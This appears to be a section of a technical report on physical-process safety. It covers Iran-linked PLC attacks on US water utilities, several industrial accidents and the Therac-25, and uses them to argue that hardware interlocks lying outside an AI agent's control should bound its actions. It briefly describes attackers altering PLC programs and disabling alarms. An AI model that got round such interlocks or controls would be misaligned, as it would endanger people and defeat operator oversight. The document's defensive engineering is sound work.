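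Manual control and a full water tower limited the harm in Braham, and neither is an information security control. The FBI and EPA found that the effects elsewhere also depended on whether staff could switch to manual operation, and on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it. They advise utilities to practise running their systems by hand.

Most of their other advice is about access. Utilities should take PLCs off the public internet, set strong passwords and limit which devices may connect. On some PLCs the attackers had switched on password protection, which suggests the owners had never done so. These basic measures would probably not have stopped Stuxnet's makers, but they could have prevented many of the July incidents.

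The July attacks mainly harmed availability, because operators lost sight and control of their equipment, although at least one organisation also found altered control programs at several sites. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and other agencies, describes an earlier campaign, under way since at least March, against PLCs in the water and energy sectors and in local government. In that campaign, which had more in common with Stuxnet, the attackers copied control programs, then altered them and falsified data on operators' screens.

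Some of these changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition with no warning to operators. At one site, the new instructions overrode those that kept the process within safe limits. In a few cases, the campaign disrupted operations and cost the victims money.

The tank's 95 °C limit would be just as exposed, because an attacker who can rewrite the PLC's program can delete the limit along with the alarm.

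### Who attacked the water systems

The seven US agencies that issued the advisory attribute the campaign since March to a group affiliated with Iran. They say the campaign escalated, probably in response to hostilities between Iran and the United States and Israel. They did not name an attacker in their July warnings about the newer wave.

On 10 August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing two unnamed people, reported that US intelligence agencies were confident that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was responsible for that wave. The two said the agencies had made no formal attribution partly because they still disagreed about which group within the corps had carried it out. One also suggested a reluctance to contradict President Trump, who had said he did not think Iran was responsible. Trump instead blamed Minnesota's state government, without evidence, as Fortune noted.

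The public evidence that Iran was responsible is circumstantial. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Iran's record of attacks on water systems, including a 2020 attempt to raise chlorine levels in Israel's supply, and the choice of PLCs as targets. Both are consistent with Iranian responsibility, but Vassil Roussev, director of a cybersecurity centre at Louisiana State University New Orleans, told PolitiFact that a third party could imitate an attacker's known methods and code.

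TechRadar still described the attribution as unconfirmed on 27 August. Three months later, Teale (2026) called the attacks "Iran-linked" in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*. By then, more than 100 water systems had contacted the Water Watch Center, a support service that opened in August.

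## Plant failures and robot accidents in which no one broke in

Pumps, valves and robots have also caused serious harm without an attacker. In December 2005, the Taum Sauk power station in Missouri pumped water into a full reservoir until part of the dam collapsed. The company's own staff controlled the pumps, which worked properly.

### The Taum Sauk reservoir

Taum Sauk stores energy by pumping water to a mountaintop reservoir and later letting it run back down through turbines. Operators at another of the company's sites started and stopped the pumps remotely. The reservoir had no spillway to carry excess water away safely, so preventing an overflow depended on measuring the water level and stopping the pumps in time.

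The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the plant, appointed three engineers to find the technical causes. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, traced the overflow to changes that the owner, AmerenUE, made in autumn 2004. The company lined the reservoir to reduce leaks and replaced the water-level sensors. The new sensors hung deep in the water inside plastic pipes and measured pressure, which a PLC converted into a level:

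displayed level = *z* + *p* / (ρ · *g*)

Here *z* is the sensor height assumed in the PLC's program, *p* the water pressure, ρ the density of water and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. If the sensor moves up by a metre, it has a metre less water above it, and the displayed level is a metre too low.

The installers did not bolt the pipes to the reservoir's concrete face, because bolts would have pierced the new liner. The pipes came loose from their supports, probably because of strong currents from the pumps. As the pipes bent sideways, they pulled the sensors upward.

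By late September 2005, employees knew that the display was wrong. They climbed onto a vehicle beside the wall on top of the dam and saw the water within 10 cm of the top, although the display showed the usual full level. They excluded from the average one sensor that disagreed with the other two, and added 12 cm to the displayed level. In October they noticed that the pipes had moved. They did not fasten them, but lowered the pumps' automatic stopping points by 60 cm, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", according to an internal message. The new margin was enough for a small error, but the error kept growing.

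If the level control failed, a backup system was supposed to stop the pumps, using two probes near the top of the wall that each completed a circuit when wet. In November 2004 both probes were below the lowest point of the wall, and either one could stop the pumps. Someone later raised them, and a change to the PLC's program meant that the pumps would stop only after both probes had stayed wet for 60 seconds. An employee thought the probes' heights were meant to keep waves from stopping the pumps unnecessarily.

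The dam had settled unevenly over 40 years, so the top of the wall was no longer level. The upper probe hung below the top of the wall at its own location, but above the tops of 33 other wall panels. The heights below are relative to the lowest panel.

| Level | Height relative to the lowest point of the wall |
|---|---|
| Upper backup probe | 21 cm above |
| Highest actual water level, as estimated afterwards | 12 to 20 cm above |
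| Automatic stop for both pumps | 85 cm below |
| Level displayed when the last pump stopped | 1 m below |

On the evening of 13 December, both pumps were running, but the displayed level stayed flat for 12 minutes while the water should have risen by about 60 cm. Hendron and colleagues concluded that the sensors were probably moving up as fast as the water. A pressure gauge in the power station below also measured the level. That morning it had read 1.3 metres higher than the reservoir's sensors, but the plant did not use it to control the pumps, partly because it was less accurate.

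One pump stopped automatically at 4:39 the next morning. Water began to run over the wall at about 5:07, and an operator stopped the other pump by hand at 5:15, just before the PLC would have stopped it. By then the dam was failing. A gap in it grew to about 220 metres wide, and 5.4 million cubic metres of water ran out in about 25 minutes. Nobody died, but according to Courthouse News the flood swept away a state park caretaker's home and injured the family of five.

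Investigators disagreed on how much they could establish about the probes. Hendron and colleagues found no document or witness explaining when or why someone had raised them. The state police concluded that employees had raised them and had in effect disabled the alarms, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007). The state's utility regulator, the Missouri Public Service Commission, later reopened its inquiry. By then FERC had fined the company $15 million, the largest fine in its history, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Regulators reopen Taum Sauk investigation*. The commission said in its new report that the plant's manager and a contractor had moved the probes a year before the collapse, the newspaper reported.

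The commission's staff called the collapse "entirely avoidable", according to Water Power Magazine, because the company had known for more than two months that the sensors were unreliable.

Comments in the PLC's program and a revised drawing gave the heights of the probes, but investigators found the probes more than 20 cm above the recorded positions. Protecting those records from tampering would not have corrected them.

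Hendron and colleagues concluded that a spillway large enough for both pumps would have prevented the failure. It would have worked without any measurement. They also mention Cabin Creek, a similar reservoir in Colorado that had no spillway either. Its pumps once overfilled it too, but the dam survived, largely because its builders had used clean, well-compacted rock and a gentler slope. The damage from the same control error therefore depends on what the structure can withstand.

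### The Merrimack Valley gas explosions

At Taum Sauk the sensors gave a false reading. In the gas explosions in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, on 13 September 2018, the pressure readings were accurate but came from the wrong pipe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence in detail in *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019).

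Columbia Gas of Massachusetts supplied the area through old low-pressure pipes. At 14 stations, regulators reduced the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about half a pound, which is what household appliances use. A regulator is a valve with its own control loop. A thin pipe called a sensing line carries the pressure of the street main back to the regulator, which opens when that pressure falls and closes when it rises. Each station had two regulators in a row, the second as a backup.

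The company was replacing a cast-iron main with a plastic one. At the station on Winthrop Avenue in Lawrence, the sensing lines of both regulators were still attached to the cast-iron main. Shortly before 4 p.m., a crew about half a mile away closed the valves that connected the old main to the rest of the system. With no new gas coming in, the pressure in the old main fell. Both regulators opened further to restore it, but the gas they let through went into the plastic main. The pressure in the old main kept falling, so the regulators kept opening until they were fully open.

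High-pressure gas reached stoves and boilers across three towns. Fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, and a falling chimney killed an 18-year-old man in a car. Ambulances took 22 people to hospital, and the authorities asked more than 50,000 residents to leave their homes.

NTSB tested the regulators afterwards and found that they "functioned as designed". The construction crew had also followed its written instructions, which did not include moving the sensing lines because nobody had prepared a plan for that job. The digital maps that the project's engineer used did not show sensing lines. NTSB named the company's weak engineering management as the probable cause and inadequate protection against excess pressure as a contributing cause.

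Both regulators took their readings from the same pipe, so they were not independent. NTSB calls the loss of both at once a common mode failure. The station still met the federal rule, which requires a design that prevents any single incident from disabling both. The rule's examples are an explosion in the station's vault and a collision with a vehicle, and a routine pipe replacement half a mile away is harder to foresee from these.

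The company knew about the danger. In 2015 its parent, NiSource, had warned staff that a broken or blocked sensing line would make a regulator open too far and could cause a "catastrophic event". NiSource told them to consult the department responsible for regulators before digging within 25 feet of a station. The crew in Lawrence was more than 2,000 feet away, so the precaution did not apply, although the physical connection was the same.

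In El Paso, Texas, in 1977, a gas company shut off a section of cast-iron main that held its regulators' sensing lines, and the regulators opened in the same way as they later did in Merrimack Valley. It was one of seven accidents NTSB investigated before Merrimack Valley in which high-pressure gas entered low-pressure pipes. In Centralia, Missouri, in 1982, a digger tore off a sensing line. In East Boston in 1983, water from a broken pipe flooded a regulator and held it open. After Merrimack Valley, NTSB recommended protection that no single operator error or equipment failure could defeat.

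Monitoring gave little help because staff at the gas company's control centre in Ohio could see the pressure but could not close a valve. The centre received its first high-pressure alarm at 4:04 p.m., and two minutes later an employee called a technician. A technician reached the Winthrop Avenue station and began shutting it down at about 4:30. High-pressure gas systems avoid much of this risk because each building has its own regulator with protection against excess pressure. The company installed that type of system after the accident.

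### People within a robot's reach

A pump or regulator can be dangerous because of a wrong reading or connection, but a robot arm can be dangerous without any such error if someone is standing where it is about to move. In the first robot-related death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979, an arm used to fetch parts struck and killed a worker. The robot kept working, and no one found the body for another 30 minutes.

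The best national figures come from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", read each description to confirm that a robot was involved, and counted 41 deaths in 26 years.

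Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved robots fixed in one place, and 32 involved a robot that came into contact with the worker while moving under its own power. The descriptions of 24 deaths mentioned maintenance, including clearing jams, cleaning sensors and finding faults. Most of the machines appeared to be traditional industrial robots, which normally work inside a fenced area called a cell.

Maintenance is risky because it brings people inside the fence, often when the robot has stopped for a reason they don't yet understand. Maintenance appeared in 8 of the 19 cases up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that. The increase may reflect more detailed reports rather than greater danger, because the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011.

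The search could also have missed deaths whose descriptions contained none of Layne's search terms, and it included indirect ones, such as a fall during work on a robot. Layne had no count of the hours people spent near robots, so could not calculate a death rate from the 41 deaths. The number of deaths stayed fairly steady while yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, but this compares US deaths with global installations.

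Non-fatal injuries are more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of them, and the injuries were mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. In Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

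A death at a bottling plant in Washington State in December 2015 shows how a robot can hurt someone while its sensors and program work as intended. The plant used laser-guided driverless forklifts. Each had sensors that stopped it and sounded an alarm when something blocked its path, and it started again by itself once the path was clear. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes how investigators believe the death happened.

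A 45-year-old warehouse coordinator heard the alarm and went to remove a piece of plastic caught on the forks of a laser-guided forklift. Strips of torn pallet wrapping often blocked the sensors, according to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*. He was probably crouching under the raised forks, outside the area the sensors covered. When he pulled the plastic away, the forklift resumed its task, and the forks came down and crushed him.

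He apparently had not pressed the emergency stop before removing the obstacle, as the manufacturer's instructions said to do. But the forklift's design allowed it to restart without any sign that he had moved away. Its sensors checked whether the path was clear, but the danger depended on whether anyone was under the forks. A more accurate sensor pointed in the same direction would not have detected him.

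In another case, the Nebraska Department of Labor investigated the death of a 23-year-old worker in 1999. His foot had tripped a light sensor, which caused a computer-controlled platform to come down on him.

A robot at a plant in Michigan killed a 57-year-old maintenance technician who was in the cell next to its own. Three cells stood in a row, and the robots in the first and third could reach into the middle one to deliver and collect parts. Sliding doors separated the cells, and each cell had a gate with an interlock. According to Michigan State University's *Case 404*, the technician entered the third cell through its gate to fix a problem with the robot there, then apparently stepped over a lowered door into the middle cell. The middle cell's interlock did not register her entry because she had not opened that cell's gate. The robot from the first cell brought in a part and crushed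 her head against the equipment.

Nobody had locked out either outer robot, which means cutting its power and padlocking the switch. The state's safety regulator issued one serious citation, for this failure. The cells' programming should also have stopped the two outer robots from entering the middle cell at the same time, but both were there when she died, for reasons the published account does not explain.

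Even a machine under direct human control can move when nobody wants it to. Schoonover and colleagues report that a man operating a demolition robot in Washington State wore the remote control at his waist and bumped it against the machine while moving the power cable. The robot responded to the signal, which came from the correct remote control, and pinned him against a wall.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

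The accident closest to the case of an AI agent happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Software controlled the car's speed and direction, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

In its report on the crash, NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data.

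| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle and then predicted that she would travel along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her. |
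| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. Steering around her was no longer possible, and a one-second delay began. |
| 0.2 | The delay ended. An alarm sounded, and the software started a plan to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel. |

The car detected her early enough, but the software did not predict where she was going. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new, stationary object. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

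Uber had added the delay, which it called action suppression, to prevent violent braking for hazards that did not exist. For one second, the software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator at the start. After that second, the car would brake up to a fixed limit if it could still avoid a crash. Otherwise it would only slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

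The numbers show how these rules worked together. A car that brakes steadily at a rate *a* from a speed *v* needs a stopping distance of

*d* = *v*² / (2 · *a*)

When the delay began, the car was travelling at 70 km/h, or 19.3 metres a second, and had about 22 metres to go. Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared gives a stopping distance of about 27 metres, so the software had correctly calculated that the car could not stop in time within that limit. Tempe's police determined that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force at once. Because real brakes take a moment to reach full force, the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

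Removing the delay alone would not have helped much, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach the deceleration limit of 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Braking immediately under both limits would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to roughly 56 km/h.

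The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered these features incompatible with Uber's system because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands to follow.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's path and walking speed. Volvo's emergency braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The figure of 17 is probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and the car was travelling slightly above the top speed at which Volvo said the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. Even so, the NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Uber has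 since made Volvo's system available while its own software drives.

That left the operator as the main safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

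The NTSB's finding still leaves the software partly at fault, because it failed to predict the woman's path and its rules delayed and limited the braking. Uber knew the software was still under development and would make mistakes, so the protection around it had to handle them.

### Four causes

The cases fall into four groups. In some, the controller acted on a wrong measurement. In others, its action was right for a state the equipment was no longer in. In a third group, robots moved normally while a person was inside their working area. In several cases, someone had removed, disabled or bypassed a safeguard.

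| Case | Control action | Main cause | Other cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taum Sauk | Pumping continued | Wrong measurement | Safeguard disabled: backup probes set too high |
| Merrimack Valley | Regulators opened fully | Correct action in the wrong state | Backup relied on the same pipe |
| Washington forklift | Forks came down after a restart | Person inside the working area | Emergency stop not used |
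| Michigan robot | Arm moved a part into the next cell | Person inside the working area | Safeguard bypassed: gate and lockout not used |
| Tempe | Car continued and braked too late | Safeguard removed: factory emergency braking off | Wrong measurement: woman misclassified |

The groups overlap, so another analyst might sort some cases differently. Merrimack Valley could count as a wrong measurement, since the pressure regulators received no readings from the new main. But a better instrument on the old main would have shown the same falling pressure. The company needed to check that the readings still came from the pipe it was controlling. At Taum Sauk, by contrast, firmly anchored sensors would have stopped the pumps in time.

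The Tempe crash is also hard to classify, because the missing safeguards would not have mattered that night if the software had predicted the woman's path. It belongs under "safeguard removed" because Uber expected prediction errors and relied on other protection to catch them.

Two well-known sets of accidents fit the same groups. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software acted on readings from a faulty sensor. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, whose designers had replaced hardware interlocks with software, gave patients overdoses.

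Stronger authentication or encryption would not have prevented any of the accidents in the table. The pump commands came from authorised staff, the regulators received no network commands, and the robots and the car followed their own programs. A security review might have found some of the weaknesses, for instance by checking who could change the PLC's program at Taum Sauk, but the people who changed it had permission.

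Most of these machines were not AI agents. The PLC at Taum Sauk followed fixed rules, the gas regulators were mechanical, and most of the robots in Layne's count repeated set movements. Uber's software interpreted its surroundings and chose what to do, but it did not take instructions in ordinary language or decide which tools to use. The accidents are therefore good evidence that authorised commands can cause physical harm, but they do not provide a reliable estimate of how often an AI agent would cause it. Layne's figures end in 2017 and the US injury reports end in 2022, which is too early to provide much evidence about robots run by language models.

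An AI agent might have done better in some of these cases. All but one of the operators whom Hendron and colleagues interviewed about Taum Sauk said they had never seen anything unusual in the graphs of the water level. Software that compared those graphs with the pumps' flow could have detected 12 minutes of pumping with no rise. It would still have needed a way to stop the pumps without relying on the loose sensors.

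## Interlocks and emergency stops

The backup probes at Taum Sauk, which hung too high to stop the pumps, were part of an interlock. In an interlock, a sensor detects a physical condition, a circuit or program checks it against a requirement, and a switch or valve withholds power or permission if the requirement isn't met.

The tank needs an interlock to stop its heater from running dry. A float closes a switch when liquid covers the heater. The switch is in the circuit that feeds a contactor, a heavy-duty relay whose coil holds the heater's power contacts together. When the level falls, the switch opens, the coil loses its current and a spring pulls the contacts apart. The wiring itself does the checking, because current flows only while the switch is closed. Engineers can add conditions by connecting more switches in series or by using a programmable safety controller. With *n* conditions,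 the heater's state *h* is

*h* = *c* · *q*₁ · *q*₂ · … · *q*ₙ

where *c* is 1 if the PLC commands the heater on, and each *q* is 1 if its condition holds. A single zero keeps the heater off.

### Start permissions, trips, guards and emergency stops

A start permission prevents an action from beginning until the machine is ready. For the tank, the stirrer might have to be turning before the heater can start. A trip ends an action in progress, as the cut-off at 120 °C does. One device can do both jobs. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires mechanical power presses, which stamp metal parts, to have a control that prevents a stroke from starting or continuing unless the drive motor has power and is turning forward.

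Some presses use a light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening, for both starting and stopping. Under a 1988 OSHA rule, the press may start its cycle automatically when the curtain shows that the danger zone is empty. If something enters while the press is closing, the same system stops it. The automatic start saves the operator from pressing a button for each part, but a curtain that missed a hand could both start the press and fail to stop it.

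A guard interlock connects a gate, door or cover to the machine's power, so opening the guard stops the machine. If the machine is slow to stop, a lock can keep the guard shut until it has stopped. The interlock detects the position of the gate, not of the person, which is why the one in Michigan did not detect the technician.

An emergency stop relies on a person to do the sensing and checking. It is therefore useful against dangers the designers did not foresee, but only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time.

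After a trip or an emergency stop, the machine should stay off until someone deliberately resets it. The driverless forklift in Washington State did not require such a reset. OSHA (2013) requires manually reset trip and emergency switches on the rolling machines that process rubber and plastics. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), known as ISO 13855, also covers where to put the reset button so that nobody can reach it from inside the guarded area.

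### When the power fails

The float switch has to carry current to keep the heater on. A power cut, a broken wire or a loose connector therefore turns the heater off, just as a low level in the tank does. If the switch had to send current to turn the heater off, a broken wire would disable the protection, and people might not notice until the tank ran dry. OSHA applies the same principle to presses, where the control must disengage the clutch automatically if its power or air pressure fails.

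This design can still fail if the contactor's contacts weld together, which keeps the heater on after the coil has lost its current. For this reason, engineers often put two contactors in series and check that both have opened. The design also causes some unnecessary stops, since a brief power cut will shut down a working machine.

The safe state can differ between parts of the same plant. If a tank holds a reaction that gives off heat, the heater should switch off in a power cut, but the cooling valve should spring open and the stirrer should keep running on backup power. A robot arm holding a heavy part needs brakes that grip when the power fails, or the arm will drop. A fast-spinning rotor may stop sooner if its motor brakes it before the power is cut.

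An aircraft cannot safely be switched off in flight, so its designers use duplicate systems and simpler backup controls to keep enough of it working to land. If the autopilot is faulty, the pilots can disconnect it and fly the aircraft themselves. Similarly, when an AI agent runs a process that cannot safely be switched off, a simpler controller or a person must be able to take over if the agent is cut off.

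### How far away a guard must be

An interlock that detects a person must stop the machine before the person reaches the dangerous part. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, the 2024 edition calculates the minimum distance as

*S* = (*K* · *T*) + *D*DS + *Z*

*K* is the speed at which the person approaches, 2,000 mm a second for an arm or 1,600 for walking. *T* is the total time from detection until the machine is safe, including the response of the safety devices, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. *D*DS is how far a part of the body can pass the safeguard before triggering it, and *Z* allows for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

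Suppose a light curtain protects a robot that takes 0.5 seconds in total to stop. At 2,000 mm a second the distance is 1,000 mm. Because this is more than 500 mm, the standard permits the lower speed, which gives

1,600 · 0.5 = 800 mm

before any allowance. If *D*DS is 100 mm and *Z* is 50 mm, the curtain must be at least 950 mm from the danger. If worn brakes later raise the stopping time to 0.75 seconds, the distance becomes 1,350 mm, and the curtain is 400 mm too close even though it still works perfectly. Pilz says engineers who measure the stopping time should use the highest of ten results. The American formula for presses, in OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, uses almost the same speed, 63 inches a second, and can include extra time for variations in braking.

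The 2024 edition also covers machines that move towards the person. Pilz gives the extra distance, for a machine travelling at a steady speed *v*₀, as

*S*M = *v*₀ · *T* − (*d* / 2) · *t*m²

where *d* is the rate of braking and *t*m the braking time. A mobile robot that travels at 1,000 mm a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes to a stop in 0.4 seconds covers another 300 mm. The minimum distance rises from 800 to 1,100 mm before the other allowances.

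These speeds come from practical experience with walking and reaching. The ISO standard excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies only to people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 5 metres a second would cover 2.5 metres in the half-second the robot takes to stop. The standard also excludes heat, radiation and objects that a machine throws out, because a greater distance may not protect people from them.

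The calculation also shows why the stop signal should not pass through an AI agent. If the agent took two seconds to respond, the curtain would have to be 3.2 metres farther away. A test on a sputtering machine, which coats surfaces with thin films, showed that software aborts can be slow.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from court papers and regulators' records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

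The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over a wide area. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target that converted it into X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. In a third position, the turntable held a mirror and a light for aligning the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The main danger was that the strong beam would fire with the wrong equipment in front of it.

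The Therac-20, which preceded the Therac-25, had mechanical interlocks that kept it from operating unsafely and independent circuits that monitored the beam. It was based on a machine that could work without a computer. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of these protections. It could still cut its power after some hardware faults, but software checks replaced many of the hardware interlocks.

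One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing some code from earlier models. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses below are estimates, and hospitals that later reproduced the faults measured widely different values.

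| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Needed surgery; survived with minor disability |
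| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died from the overdose after five months |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died from the overdose after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of complications related to the overdose |

In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed a correction made during that time. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position, while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The software apparently did not check that the turntable position matched the beam settings.

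The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one, because the strong beam had overwhelmed the radiation detectors. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected only its own developers to use such messages. In March the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The operator pressed "P" for "proceed", as she usually did after a pause, and the beam hit the patient again while he was getting up to find help.

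The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator after the April accident until they could reproduce the fault. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

A different fault caused the 1987 accident at Yakima. While the machine prepared for treatment, the software repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. The counter could hold numbers only up to 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" while the counter was at zero, and the beam came on with the turntable still in the mirror position. Investigators never established the causes of the first three accidents, though an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the one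 at Yakima.

The Therac-20 provides the best evidence for the value of hardware interlocks, because its software contained the same fault that caused the Tyler accidents. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that the machine's fuses and circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students were using it, then not at all for months. The students had triggered the fault by correcting their entries in unusual ways, but the protective circuits kept the beam off. The circuits also made the fault easy to overlook, because for years it caused only blown fuses.

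The Therac-25's shut-off for excessive radiation was also too slow. It triggered only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough for a patient to receive a huge overdose. AECL later added a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse, without relying on the software.

AECL had several warnings. After the Hamilton accident, it blamed a faulty switch, modified the turntable's sensors and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at Yakima later cited this claim as a reason they had not suspected an overdose. In November 1985, Canada's radiation protection bureau asked for an independent device to check the turntable's position. Four of the six overdoses happened after that request. The device would probably have prevented the last one, because the turntable was in the wrong position.

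In February 1987 the US and Canadian authorities told AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine. The FDA had concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation and asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable. The final plan that July included this interlock, the single-pulse circuit and more than 20 software changes.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on a single cause. AECL investigated reports badly, trusted unrealistic risk estimates and apparently did little testing of individual parts of the software. Better software could have caught some of its own errors. But they conclude that software should never have sole responsibility for safety, because fixing each error as it appeared did not make the machine safe. The Therac-25's software checks ran in the same program as the errors they were supposed to catch, so they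 were not an independent barrier.

Thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaced hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants. Where hardware backups remained, software often controlled them, so a single error could disable both the software protection and its backup.

### What an interlock does against an AI agent

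The formula for the tank's heater has no term for the sender's identity, credentials or reasons. If an agent commands 80 °C when the tank is almost empty, the float switch keeps the heater off.

The interlock must also be outside the agent's control. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". The paper draws on experience with agents at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility near Chicago. Firmware, the control system or fixed program code should enforce the limits and interlocks, and refuse any request that violates them before it reaches the equipment. Instructions in the agent's prompt don't count as protection, because the model may misinterpret them.

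One of the facility's tools sends an agent's commands to a server that runs one operation at a time, so the server rejects a command to move a motor while a scan is in progress. This interlock checks only the server's own activity, so it cannot detect an operator moving the motor by hand or another program that bypasses the server. Du and colleagues state that it works only if nothing else controls the instrument.

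Even a well-made hardware interlock covers only the hazards its designers listed. A float switch, for example, does not protect against a broken stirrer, a wrong ingredient or a blocked vent. An agent that can combine many actions may reach dangerous states that nobody considered when a simple program did the job. The designers therefore need to repeat the hazard analysis when an agent takes over, even if the equipment stays the same.

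### Maintenance bypasses and false trips

Maintenance technicians sometimes need a machine to move with a guard open, for instance to see where a robot is misaligned, so many machines have a way to suspend an interlock. A good bypass replaces the lost protection with another kind, such as slow movement that continues only while the technician holds a switch. AECL's final changes to the Therac-25 included a foot switch of this type for certain movements and prevented anyone from entering service mode during a treatment.

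An agent could send a command while someone is working on the machine. Du and colleagues recommend a software lock that lets only one person or program command an instrument at a time and lets an operator take control back from the agent. This helps when someone has to adjust the machine with the power on. For work within a robot's reach, cutting the power and padlocking the switch is safer because it also protects against faults in the software lock.

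People also bypass or ignore interlocks because of frequent false trips. One Therac-25 clinic had an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and an operator testified that she had become insensitive to them. She had also learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. If a machine gave 40 false alarms a day for 250 working days and one real alarm a year, an operator who pressed "proceed" every time would be wrong about once in 10,000 alarms.

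The Therac-25 let operators resume treatment after some faults up to five times before it required a full reset. Canada's regulator asked the manufacturer, AECL, to make dose-rate faults stop the treatment completely, but AECL only reduced the limit from five to three. The final version stopped the treatment after any dose-related fault and made the operator enter all the settings again.

Designers can reduce false trips by requiring several readings to agree or to last for a set time, as at Taum Sauk, but this also delays real trips. More reliable sensors or a wider margin between normal operation and the trip point can avoid some of this trade-off.

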